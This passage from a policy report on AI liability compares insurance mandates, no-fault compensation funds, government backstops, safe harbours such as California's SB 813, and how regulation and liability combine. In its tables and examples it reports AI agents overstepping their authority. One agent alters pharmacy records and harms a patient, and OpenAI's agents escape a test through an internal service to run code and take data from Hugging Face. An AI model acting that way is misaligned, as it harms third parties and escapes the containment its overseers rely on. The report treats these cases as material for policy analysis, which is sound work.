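It is uncertain whether a mutual would use that power. Suppose five developers like the one in the example own it. The precaution would cost them $250m a year between them and reduce the mutual's expected payments by only $10m. But it would also lower the yearly chance of an accident at one of the five by about half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $250m a year to the group if an accident would cost the members at least $50bn together, including damages they pay themselves, lost customers and harsher laws. A $50bn loss is plausible for companies worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars. Their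 main reason to be strict would then be fear of an accident that sets back the whole AI industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, and the insurance would mostly give them a way to act on that fear.

An insurance mandate works only if developers can be held liable for harm. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if companies do not expect courts to hold them responsible, because of gaps in the law or a legal safe harbour, their premiums will not reflect the harm they do. If a state required $2bn of cover but shielded developers from lawsuits, policies would be very cheap and the mandate would not improve safety.

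### Pricing, capacity and captives

The most common objection is that nobody can price a catastrophe that has never happened. Trout answers that insurers have done reasonably well with rare disasters they knew they were covering. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor operated. He says this was roughly right, while the latest government report at the time put the chance at one in 20,000. Insurers did much worse with dangers they had not considered. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5bn, and many then limited or stopped their terrorism cover.

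Insurers could be made to think about specific AI disasters before they happen. The US Treasury already does something similar for terrorism. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that each year the Treasury gives insurers an imaginary attack and asks what they would lose. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017. The 2026 scenario includes a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia. In an AI version, insurers could estimate how many policies would pay out if one widely used model failed.

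Nuclear insurers had an advantage, though, because a reactor changes little from year to year, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times during a policy. Trout accepts that insurers may have to price by crude measures, such as how widely a company deploys its models. This would discourage excessive use, but developers would pay no less for being careful, so insurers would have to rely on conditions and inspections to encourage care.

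Uncertainty might help by giving developers a reason to show that their controls work. At the rates insurers mentioned to Trout, $2bn of cover would cost $120m to $200m a year, while the expected loss in the running example is only $4m, so almost all of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty. If evidence that a developer's controls worked persuaded the insurer to lower the rate from 8% to 5%, the developer would save $60m, more than the precaution costs. The developer would need to produce evidence that an outsider could check, and the insurer would need staff able to judge it.

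*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, makes two proposals that would supply some of that evidence. NIST would keep a database of AI incidents, and the government would license verifiers to check companies against auditable standards. A third proposal gives a role to the national association of state insurance commissioners, who regulate most American insurance. The database would address the shortage of data that held back cyber insurers, provided that companies had to report near misses as well as accidents. Licensed verifiers could spare each insurer from building its own team of AI experts, though every insurer that relied on the same verifier would share its mistakes. Allen's main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI. Better data would help with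 both adoption and safety, but cheaper cover alone would mainly encourage companies to use more AI.

Capacity is a harder problem than pricing. Trout finds that the largest single policies provide a few billion dollars of cover and that no company seems to have more than about $20bn in total. American property and liability insurers together have about $1.1tn in spare capital to support all their policies, including those for storms, fires and car crashes. Giving five developers $60bn of cover each would put $300bn of that at risk from one technology. No private insurer could therefore sell the $60bn policy in the running example, though the example is still useful for showing how incentives work.

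A mutual would not solve this quickly, since its money comes from its members. If five developers each paid $100m a year and had no accidents, they would need four years to save $2bn. Until then they would have to promise further payments or find reinsurers to share the risk. Even $2bn would pay only 2% of the damages after a $100bn accident. Trout argues that the cover only has to be large enough to make the insurer take the risk seriously. That is a fair argument about prevention, but most victims would still have to rely on the developer's own assets or on public money.

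Trout would not let captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company, satisfy the mandate. The largest companies may object that they don't need an outside insurer, and Alphabet and Microsoft already own captives. If a developer can pay for an accident itself, a captive lets it avoid paying for an insurer's profit and keep its secrets. But a captive adds no outside judgement, because its parent can overrule it, and it gives no protection from the parent's bankruptcy unless it holds separate assets or buys reinsurance. If captives counted, smaller developers would also have to find cover without the largest companies to share the cost.

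Barring captives imposes an unnecessary expense on a rich and careful company, but it provides an inspection by someone who loses money if the inspection is poor. Neither a captive nor an auditor on a fixed fee can offer that. A mutual with five members would be only partly independent, since the companies it inspects would choose its board. Trout relies on two safeguards to stop the members from agreeing to treat one another leniently: no single member could control the board, and the mutual would need a high financial rating. Outside directors and a public supervisor would strengthen these safeguards.

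## Compensation funds and government backstops

When neither a developer nor its insurer can pay in full, victims need another source of money. Governments have arranged one in advance for a few older hazards. Some run no-fault schemes, which pay victims without proof that anyone was at fault. Others provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above what companies and insurers cover.

### Designing a no-fault scheme

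In the medicines example, a patient got the wrong dose after an AI agent changed a pharmacy's records. Before a fund could compensate her, its designers would have to decide who would pay into it. They could charge frontier developers, the start-ups that sell agents, the businesses that use agents, or taxpayers. Frontier developers are the easiest to charge because there are few of them, and they can pass the cost on to their customers.

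The scheme also needs a list of qualifying injuries. If it covered any injury in which AI "played a part", officials would argue at length over what that means. A narrower rule might cover bodily injury after an AI agent changed a medical record without permission.

The standard of proof can then be much lower than in court. The patient might only have to produce the pharmacy's log of the change and a hospital record showing that she got the wrong dose within two days. Assessing each claim individually would be fairer but slower than paying a fixed award, which would give some people too much and others too little.

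Finally, lawmakers have to decide whether the patient can still sue. The scheme could replace lawsuits, let her choose between the fund and a lawsuit once she knows what the fund would pay, or pay her first and let her sue for the rest. Companies are more willing to contribute if the scheme protects them from lawsuits, but that protection also gives them less reason to prevent harm.

### The vaccine programme

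Lawsuits over children's vaccines drove several American makers out of the market in the early 1980s. Congress feared shortages and in 1986 created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains the rules. A tax of $0.75 on each dose goes into a trust fund. An official table lists the injuries associated with each of 16 vaccines and how soon the symptoms must appear. If an injury fits the table, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Other claimants must show causation through a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

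Special masters, who work much like judges, decide the claims. They can award medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for pain, but no punitive damages. The programme pays $250,000 for a death, an amount Congress set in 1986 and has not raised. Claimants must use the programme before they can sue a manufacturer for more than $1,000. They may then reject the award and go to court, though the law bars most claims over unavoidable side effects.

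*Data & Statistics* (2026), from HRSA, the health agency that helps run the programme, records 30,096 petitions filed by August 2026, of which 13,310 had succeeded and 13,360 had failed. The fund had paid about $5.0bn to claimants and $650m towards their legal costs, or 13 cents for every dollar that reached a claimant. That is well below the dollar or more that Shavell cites for litigation, although it excludes the cost of the government's own lawyers and medical reviewers. But legal costs have grown, to 45 cents for each dollar paid to claimants in the 2025 financial year.

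The programme is also slow. Cases take two to three years on average, and more than 3,400 were pending in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that yearly filings had risen 62% in a decade while the law still allowed only eight special masters. Another weakness is that the health secretary can change the table, and so decide who benefits from the presumption. In January 2021 a secretary issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, but it was rescinded before it affected claimants.

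A separate American scheme, which handles COVID-19 vaccines, shows how much payouts depend on the rules of proof. It requires stronger scientific evidence and gives claimants one year to file. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), officials had decided 8,004 claims by June 2026, denying 7,855 and paying 90 people. Most of these claimants cannot sue the manufacturer either.

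The vaccine tax does not encourage safety, because makers pay the same $0.75 however many people their vaccines injure. This weakness is tolerable because the Food and Drug Administration requires trials before approval and officials monitor side effects afterwards. The United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI.

### The nuclear scheme

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to cover claims from nuclear accidents and to encourage private investment by capping what operators could owe. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that plant owners buy $500m of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country helps to pay. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts these contributions at up to about $158m for each of 95 reactors.

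The two layers add up to about $15.5bn. The regulator puts the total at more than $16bn, probably because it includes a 5% surcharge that the law allows. Operators pay the levy in instalments of at most about $25m per reactor each year, so collecting the full levy would take more than six years. Once the money runs out, operators owe nothing more. Congress has promised to act if victims need further help, but it has not set any money aside.

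The scheme worked well for victims in its one major test, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71m, which the first layer covered easily, and operators have never had to pay the levy. A much worse accident would overwhelm the scheme. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost more than $60bn, about four times what the American pool could pay.

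Operators with good and bad safety records pay the same levy, so it does little to reward care at any one plant. But it gives each operator a reason to worry about the others and to support inspections by the industry's own institute. The cap weakens the incentive to prevent accidents, since it spares operators the cost of the largest ones. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that this subsidy was worth about $22m per reactor a year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3m.

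### The terrorism backstop

The US terrorism-risk programme reimburses insurers rather than paying victims directly. Congress created it in 2002, after many insurers withdrew terrorism cover. Insurers must offer this cover, and the government shares their losses if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack and the industry's losses exceed $200m. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the affected types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and the programme covers no more than $100bn of losses in a year.

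Suppose an insurer with $10bn in premiums receives $5bn of claims. It pays the first $2bn and 20% of the remaining $3bn, or $2.6bn in total, and the government pays the other $2.4bn. The Treasury charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, but it must later recover some of the money through a surcharge on policyholders.

In the programme's first 20 years, the Treasury certified no attack, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the programme paid no claims. It did keep cover available to businesses whose lenders required it. However, Allen reports that an insurance-industry study describes the programme as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence of moral hazard. Moral hazard may matter less for terrorism than for AI, because the owner of an office tower can do little to stop a terrorist plot, whereas an AI developer controls much of the risk that its models create.

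### Saving up or paying afterwards

A compensation fund for AI could collect money before an accident, as the vaccine programme does. If the developer in the running example paid a yearly levy of $200m, equal to the expected harm without the precaution, the fund would hold $600m after three years, or 0.6% of the damages from a $100bn accident. Ignoring interest, it would need 500 years to save the full amount. The levy would be large enough on average over many centuries, but the accident might happen next month. The levy could not cover the interest on a loan for the full amount either, because 4% interest on $100bn is $4bn a year, 20 times the levy.

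The nuclear scheme avoids this problem by collecting most of the money after an accident. If five AI developers each pledged $5bn, victims could receive $25bn, or 25% of the damages, even if the accident happened in the first year. But developers might be unable to pay. If the accident bankrupted the developer that caused it, the pledges would be worth $20bn, and the others might lose customers and investors just as their payments fell due. A law could require bank guarantees, which would make the pledges safer but more expensive.

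Catastrophe bonds are another source of money. Their investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report led by the insurance start-up AIUC, lists them as a possible way to cover AI catastrophes. The money would be available at once, but investors would have as much trouble pricing the risk as insurers do.

### Making the levy reward care

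The next table shows how much the $50m precaution would save the developer under three schemes, assuming the developer cannot be sued for anything beyond its payments.

| Scheme | Expected yearly payment without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat yearly levy | $200m | $200m | $0 |
| Levy based on risk | $200m | $100m | $100m |
| $5bn pledge, due after an accident | $10m | $5m | $5m |

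The developer takes the precaution only under the risk-based levy. Without any scheme, the precaution would save the developer $10m a year, so a flat levy, like a flat insurance premium, makes the developer less careful. The pledge halves the saving to $5m. As under Friedman's plan for shared liability, the rivals would save money too, but the five companies together would save only $25m.

Risk-based charges have worked in workers' compensation, another no-fault scheme. American employers pay for workers' injuries even if they were not careless, and large employers with more claims generally pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and W. Kip Viscusi estimated in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (1989) that deaths at work would be over 20% more common without the system. But factories have enough injuries to show which ones are dangerous. An AI fund would have to base its levy on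 inspections and tests, and the levy would have to reflect at least half of the true reduction in risk to make the precaution worthwhile.

### Three proposals for AI

One proposal would make companies pay into a fund before they put a high-risk AI product on the market. Independent experts would assess the risk, and the payment would be proportional to it. The experts would also collect data on what the product did in use. The payment would not depend on a later lawsuit, which a company may escape by settling cheaply or going bankrupt.

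The effect on safety would depend on whether the company got its money back. If the fund returned the payment after several safe years, it would be a deposit, and would cost the company only what it could have earned on the money. At 5% a year, the $50m precaution would be worthwhile only if it cut the required deposit by at least $1bn. A deposit would be hardest on start-ups, which have less cash. A single assessment before release would also become outdated as the developer updated its model.

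*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would have to buy protection from the government for catastrophes that no private insurer could cover, at a fee based on their own risk. A developer with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $10tn catastrophe would pay $1bn a year.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers themselves. Each expert would give an estimate and predict what the others would say, and would earn more for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy even though nobody can check the answers against past catastrophes. The fees would help pay for safety research, which addresses the public-goods problem that liability cannot solve.

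One advantage of this plan over lawsuits and ordinary insurance is that developers would pay in advance for the risk of a catastrophe that left no court to award damages. But the survey rewards experts for giving their honest opinions, which can all be wrong. Developers would also have a reason to collude on low estimates, since a lower fee would be worth far more to them than the payment for a good answer.

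The third idea is to compensate victims across borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a victim can probably pursue the local company, but it is unclear whether the American developer owes anything. Countries also differ widely in their insurance markets and in how well their courts work. An international fund could spare victims the need to find the right court.

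Tran draws on nuclear and vaccine schemes for principles such as strict liability and pooled funds, but deliberately does not design an institution because countries are competing over AI. The international treaty on oil spills from tankers shows how serious that obstacle is. Companies that import oil by sea contribute to funds that pay for spills, in proportion to the oil they receive. The United States never joined, and the treaty can work without one large importer. However, an AI fund without American or Chinese developers would have few companies to charge.

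### Calls for an American backstop

The AIUC-led report favours a layered backstop. As Allen summarises it, insurers and companies would bear roughly the first $500m of a catastrophe, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), the report estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100bn, the same as in the running example, and the wider economic losses in the trillions. If the pool held $25bn, the government would have to cover nearly three-quarters of the direct damage or leave victims unpaid.

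Allen also prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism model, because it puts the industry's money at risk before the taxpayer's. He wants Congress to prepare a backstop but introduce it in stages, since nobody can set its size sensibly without data on losses. The law would have to specify which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them. Vague wording could delay payment for years. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over $1.4bn until 2024, because the insurers argued that the attack was an act of war.

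Many of the people calling for a backstop would benefit from one. AIUC sells AI insurance, and other insurers helped write its report, as did researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Fathom, which promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored Allen's research. Hindustan Times reports that some unnamed industry officials have also called for a government liability backstop. Anthropic has warned investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. That warning is a risk disclosure, not a request for public money.

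Correlated losses are the strongest argument for a backstop. In the earlier example, an insurer with 1,000 customers had a 1% yearly chance of owing $1bn because of a fault in a model that all the customers used. Suppose the government paid 80% of losses above $200m. The insurer would then need $360m in reserve instead of $1bn, and at a 5% return the yearly cost of that reserve would fall from $50m to $18m. The government can borrow after an accident, so it does not need a reserve. Its expected cost would be $6.4m a year. If it charged the insurer that much, cover would still be far cheaper than without the backstop, and taxpayers would not be subsidising it on average.

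Opponents have two objections. Some people in government and industry oppose shielding developers from liability because they think the threat of paying makes developers manage risks properly, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. This objection applies to the cap in the nuclear scheme, but a government could promise to pay victims without capping what a developer owes. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt there is much of a problem to solve. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised insurance market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks.

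Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. But a free guarantee can change behaviour before anyone uses it. Trout says companies take too little care partly because they expect a government rescue to limit their losses ("charity hazard"). Governments often help after disasters, so companies may expect a rescue even without a formal backstop. A government could at least charge developers for the guarantee in advance.

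### Speed, facts and deterrence

A government can also set up a fund after the event. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a fund for the injured and for the families of the dead. It paid about $7bn to more than 5,500 claimants in under three years, with an average of about $2m for a death. Claimants gave up the right to sue the airlines in return for payment, and 97% of the families who had lost someone applied. The fund was faster than most lawsuits would have been, but the money came from taxpayers. A rich country can arrange quick payments after a disaster if it has the political will, so creating a scheme in advance is most useful for settling who pays.

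Fewer than 100 families chose to sue instead, some of them because they wanted to know how airport security had failed. Claimants rarely learn such things from no-fault schemes. Of the 11,050 successful vaccine claims filed between 2006 and 2024, a special master or judge decided only 534 after weighing both sides' evidence. Another 6,506 were settled without the government accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury. An AI fund that worked this way might pay the patient in the medicines example without anyone finding out why the agent exceeded its authority. The law could prevent this by requiring companies to give the fund their logs and test records, and the fund to publish what it learned.

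There is also some evidence that no-fault rules can increase deaths. Cohen and Dehejia, who linked compulsory car insurance to more road deaths, also found that deaths rose in American states that adopted no-fault rules limiting drivers' liability. A fund can keep more of the deterrent if it pays victims promptly and then sues the company to recover the money. Victims would be certain of payment, and the fund would have the time and expertise to pursue a difficult case. It could still recover only what the company owned, so the largest risks would also need a risk-based levy.

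### Which AI injuries could qualify

The most common AI problems are poorly suited to a no-fault scheme. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. The damage from a false statement depends on who believed it, and copyright owners can often sue for themselves.

The vaccine table works best for injuries that rarely have another cause. If *O* people suffer an injury after exposure and *B* of them would have suffered it anyway, the share that the exposure caused is

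1 − *B*/*O*

Suppose 100 patients get a wrong dose within two days of an AI agent changing their records, and ordinary mistakes would have caused 5 of these cases anyway. If a fund paid all 100, 95 of the payments would go to people the agent had harmed. Now suppose 120 heavy users of a chatbot develop psychosis in a year, when doctors would have expected 100 cases without it. The chatbot caused one case in six, but nobody can tell which ones. A fund that presumed causation would therefore pay six people for each person the chatbot had harmed, while a court that required proof on the balance of probabilities might award compensation to none of them.

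| Injury | Could a fund define it clearly? |
|---|---|
| Injury in a crash while a car was driving itself | Yes, from the car's records |
| Wrong treatment after an agent changed a medical record without authority | Usually, if the logs survive |
| Repair costs after an AI agent broke into a computer system | Often, but the victim may not know that an AI was involved |
| Suicide or psychosis after long conversations with a chatbot | Rarely, because other causes are common |
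| Rejection by biased hiring software | Rarely, because the bias does not show who would have got the job |
| Illness in a pandemic that AI helped someone to start | The illness is clear, but the role of AI might never be |

A first scheme could reasonably cover the top two rows and leave the chatbot and hiring cases to the courts, where people can also challenge how a company designed its product. It would need a rule for missing logs, such as presuming that the agent made the change unless the business proves otherwise. Without one, a business could defeat claims by keeping no records. In a pandemic, almost no victims could prove that AI was involved, so a government would do better to pay them whatever the cause and charge developers in advance for the risk their models add.

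## The tools compared on three cases, and how they affect one another

Each tool suits some accidents better than others. A compensation fund, for example, can rarely help someone harmed by a chatbot, but it could be the main source of money for victims of a catastrophe. The table applies all seven tools to a chatbot that contributes to one user's injury, the Hugging Face break-in, and the $100bn accident in the running example. It counts licensed auditors as part of licensing.

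| Tool | Chatbot injures one user | Hugging Face break-in | $100bn accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms | Before: promises of crisis safeguards. After: bad publicity speeds up fixes | Before: little, since few outsiders could see the tests. After: OpenAI published what it found | Before: some peer pressure, if rivals keep their promises too. After: almost nothing |
| Standards | Before: shared tests of conversations about self-harm. After: evidence of what reasonable care requires | Before: rules on monitoring and containment. After: the escape route becomes a new test | Before: a way to check that the precaution works. After: lessons for other developers |
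| Licensing | Before: checks on safeguards for vulnerable users. After: an order to change the product | Before: an auditor might notice missing monitors, but a release licence would not apply. After: an order to every developer to check for the same flaw | Before: can require the precaution whatever the developer's assets. After: can stop similar models |
| Stress tests | Before: long simulated conversations. After: a check that the fix works | Before: drills that time the staff's response. After: a repeat of the escape in a safer setting | Before: practice at shutting the model down. After: faster recovery |
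| Liability | Before: a real threat, because the company can pay. After: damages, if the victim proves causation | Before: some threat, weaker if the attacker stays unknown. After: Hugging Face might recover its costs | Before: too weak to justify the precaution. After: at most $10bn |
| Compensation fund | Before: little. After: rarely pays, because other causes are common | Before: little. After: not much needed | Before: a flat levy makes the developer less careful. After: possibly the largest payment |
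| Insurance | Before: small discounts for better safeguards. After: pays, unless the policy excludes AI | Before: could require monitoring of internal tests. After: pays for part of the clean-up | Before: conditions can require the precaution. After: a $2bn policy pays 2% |

Liability does surprisingly little about the break-in, given that OpenAI was rich and eventually came forward. Damages depend on what the agents did, which was to run code on some servers and take some data. If cleaning up cost Hugging Face $20m, OpenAI would owe about $20m, even if the same agents could have shut down a hospital. Limiting damages to the actual harm would not matter if developers also expected to pay in full whenever an accident went badly, but they cannot pay for the worst accidents.

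Licensing could do more after the break-in than before it. A licensing authority can give orders to a whole industry, whereas a court's judgment binds only the company the victim sued. When the Federal Aviation Administration finds a dangerous fault in one aircraft, it can order the owners of every similar aircraft to inspect or repair theirs. An AI regulator with that power could have told all developers to check the kind of internal service that OpenAI's agents used to escape.

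Insurance would pay only 2% of the cost of the $100bn accident, but it is also useful for prevention, because if cover were compulsory, a strict insurer could insist on the $50m precaution.

### How regulation and liability can work together

Regulation and liability have different weaknesses, so each can make up for some of the other's. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that the regulator does not know exactly how dangerous each company is, and that some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. In this model, using both tools is generally better than relying on one.

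Suppose two developers look the same to a regulator, but an accident at Company A would do $3bn of harm and one at Company B would do $40bn. Each has a 1% yearly chance of an accident. Basic controls cost $10m a year and cut the chance to 0.4%, while advanced controls cost $40m and cut it to 0.2%. Both companies know how much harm they could do and can afford to pay for it, but victims succeed in holding them strictly liable only half the time.

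| Policy | Company A chooses | Company B chooses | Yearly cost of controls and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | No controls | Advanced | $150m |
| Compulsory basic controls, no liability | Basic | Basic | $192m |
| Compulsory advanced controls, no liability | Advanced | Advanced | $166m |
| Compulsory basic controls and liability | Basic | Advanced | $142m |

Under the combined policy, the rule makes Company A buy basic controls, which it would not buy under the weak threat of a lawsuit alone. Liability makes Company B do more than the rule requires. Without liability, a regulator would have to require advanced controls from both companies, which is more than Company A's risk justifies.

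Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson studied a different weakness of liability in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). In their model, companies face negligence suits but do not know how much care a court will demand. This uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care, and a minimum standard can correct that. Like Shavell, they found that the best standard is lower when companies can also be sued than when regulation is the only tool. Their model fits AI well, since no court has decided what counts as reasonable care in containing an AI agent.

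Combining the tools helps only if Company B has at least $30bn to lose. With less at stake, it will stop at basic controls, and the regulator would do better to require advanced controls from both companies. The developer in the running example has only $10bn, so lawsuits add little to regulation of its largest risk. The combination must also save more than it costs to run two systems. In the example, it saves only $8m a year compared with liability alone.

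Finally, a company that obeys the rule must remain liable. If compliance gave Company B a complete defence, the company would stop at basic controls and the total cost would rise to $192m, more than under liability alone.

### Ball's safe harbour

Some reformers nevertheless want to offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for meeting a standard. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out such a bargain:

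1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, meet its published safety standards and undergo a yearly audit.
3. In return, nobody can bring a tort claim against the developer for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
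5. The commission reviews the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations. All the developers it certified then lose their protection.

Ball mainly argues that AI will become a platform for most other activity, like electricity or the telephone network, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He thinks almost any harm involving AI could count as "reasonably foreseeable", because intelligence plays a part in everything people do. Victims would also tend to sue the richest company in the chain, whether or not it was most to blame. He worries that judges and juries without expertise would write the first real standards for frontier AI in whatever cases happened to reach them.

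The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a model may write a fraudster's words, while a phone line only carries them. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are also heavily regulated. Nuclear operators, for example, have a cap on liability but cannot run a plant without a licence. Under his plan, by contrast, a developer that disliked the certifiers' demands could decline to join and face lawsuits without the liability protection.

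Ball's safe harbour would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because he would keep developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. His example is a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. In a chatbot case, the parties would dispute what counts as "misuse". OpenAI already argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, and under the safe harbour that argument could end a similar case. In the $100bn accident, the developer's protection would depend on whether a customer had misused the model or it had escaped by itself.

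Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call safe harbours risky because nobody knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work. A protected developer has much less reason to take precautions its certifier has not asked for. They add that it would be historically unusual to grant such protection for measures as light as transparency and outside verification.

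Ball relies on the threat of revocation to keep certifiers strict. If a lenient certifier's client causes a disaster, the certifier's other clients lose their protection too, which gives companies a reason to avoid lenient certifiers. But the commission might hesitate to punish several careful companies for one company's failure. The victims of the disaster would also remain unable to sue unless revocation applied to past accidents.

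The two-company example suggests that the dispute depends on how much certifiers know about the companies. If they could tell how dangerous each company was, they could demand basic controls from A and advanced controls from B, and society would reach the $142m result without any lawsuits. If they know no more than the regulator does, they can do no better than $166m. Ball expects private certifiers to know more than a government agency would, but they would have to know nearly as much as the developers.

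He also proposes weaker versions of the protection. One would apply only to accidents below a limit, such as $500m of property damage. For larger accidents, the developer would get either a presumption that it took reasonable care or no protection at all. This would let more victims of large accidents sue, but it would remove liability for the smaller accidents that companies can pay for, where liability deters best.

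### How SB 813 lost its shield

California considered a similar bargain in SB 813, its law on independent verification organisations. Later versions of the bill gave developers less and less protection (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

| Version | What certification or an audit would do for a developer in court |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Give it a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
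| May 2025 | Create a presumption that it took reasonable care, which the victim could rebut |
| June 2026 | Give it no special protection |
| September 2026, the final law | Count as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

California's Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, both opposed the first version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The committee's analysis objected that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal. The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* was also somewhat sceptical, and warned legislators against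 settling too early what rules people should expect and who should certify compliance.

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the presumption that replaced the defence in May. The presumption protected companies much less than the defence, because a victim who sues for negligence already has to prove that the company was careless. A later rewrite of the bill dropped the presumption.

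The final law does not require any developer to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. Mondaq calls the "relevant" clause unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause could also help victims. Under a companion law, reports of audits for compliance with state law must list deficiencies and how to correct them, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. A victim's lawyer could request a report and use it to show that the company had ignored warnings. A company that expects a bad result may therefore decide against an audit, which is a serious weakness in a voluntary system.

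Like other published standards, these may matter in court even for companies that ignore them. While SB 813 was pending, the Chamber of Commerce complained that it was unclear whether the bill's standards would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

### How courts treat compliance

SB 813's clause is close to what American courts already do. In most states, breaking a safety law meant to prevent that kind of accident counts as negligence in itself, unless the company has a good excuse. Obeying the law is only evidence of care, because a legal minimum may be out of date or may not address the danger. A few states give companies more protection. Texas, for example, presumes that a maker is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk in question, but a victim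 can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

This treatment keeps most of the benefit of combining regulation with liability, because a company that could cheaply do more than the rule requires still has a reason to do so. Its disadvantage is uncertainty, since a developer could pay for every audit the state recommends and still lose before a jury that thinks it should have done something else.

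Federal approval can have a much stronger effect, because federal law overrides conflicting state law and most injury claims arise under state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a burst heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and Congress had written a clause overriding state requirements for medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a woman who had lost her arm after an injection to sue over the drug's warning label, although the agency had approved that label. Congress had written no such clause for prescription drugs.

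A federal AI licence could therefore weaken liability even if nobody intended a safe harbour. The FRONTIER Act's override targets state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but any federal AI law that left its effect on injury claims unclear could lead to years of litigation. Congress could avoid this by stating that approval does not prevent victims from suing.

### When one tool weakens another

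A compensation fund can displace lawsuits in the same way. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the American vaccine fund bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs as science advances. A fund for AI injuries could leave a similar gap, and the consequences could be worse because AI has no established regulator.

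Funds and compulsory insurance could also weaken regulation by making the problem seem solved. Legislators who had required $2bn of cover might feel less urgency about inspections. This concern is plausible, but the effect is not inevitable, since nuclear power has had both a compensation scheme and strict licensing for decades.

Payments can weaken norms as well. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of the centres began to charge parents a small fine for collecting their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently began to treat lateness as a service they could buy. A low levy on risky AI models might similarly make taking the risk seem acceptable. A developer's managers may not respond as the parents did, however, and a levy large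 enough to reflect the risk would give them a strong reason to reduce it.

The most damaging conflict may be between liability and disclosure. Standards, stress tests and insurance all depend on reports of what went wrong, but each report can help someone sue the company that wrote it. Federal law partly solves this problem in aviation. It bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in a damages suit, but allows the facts that its investigators collect. An AI law could protect a company's incident report in the same way while leaving its logs and test records available to victims.

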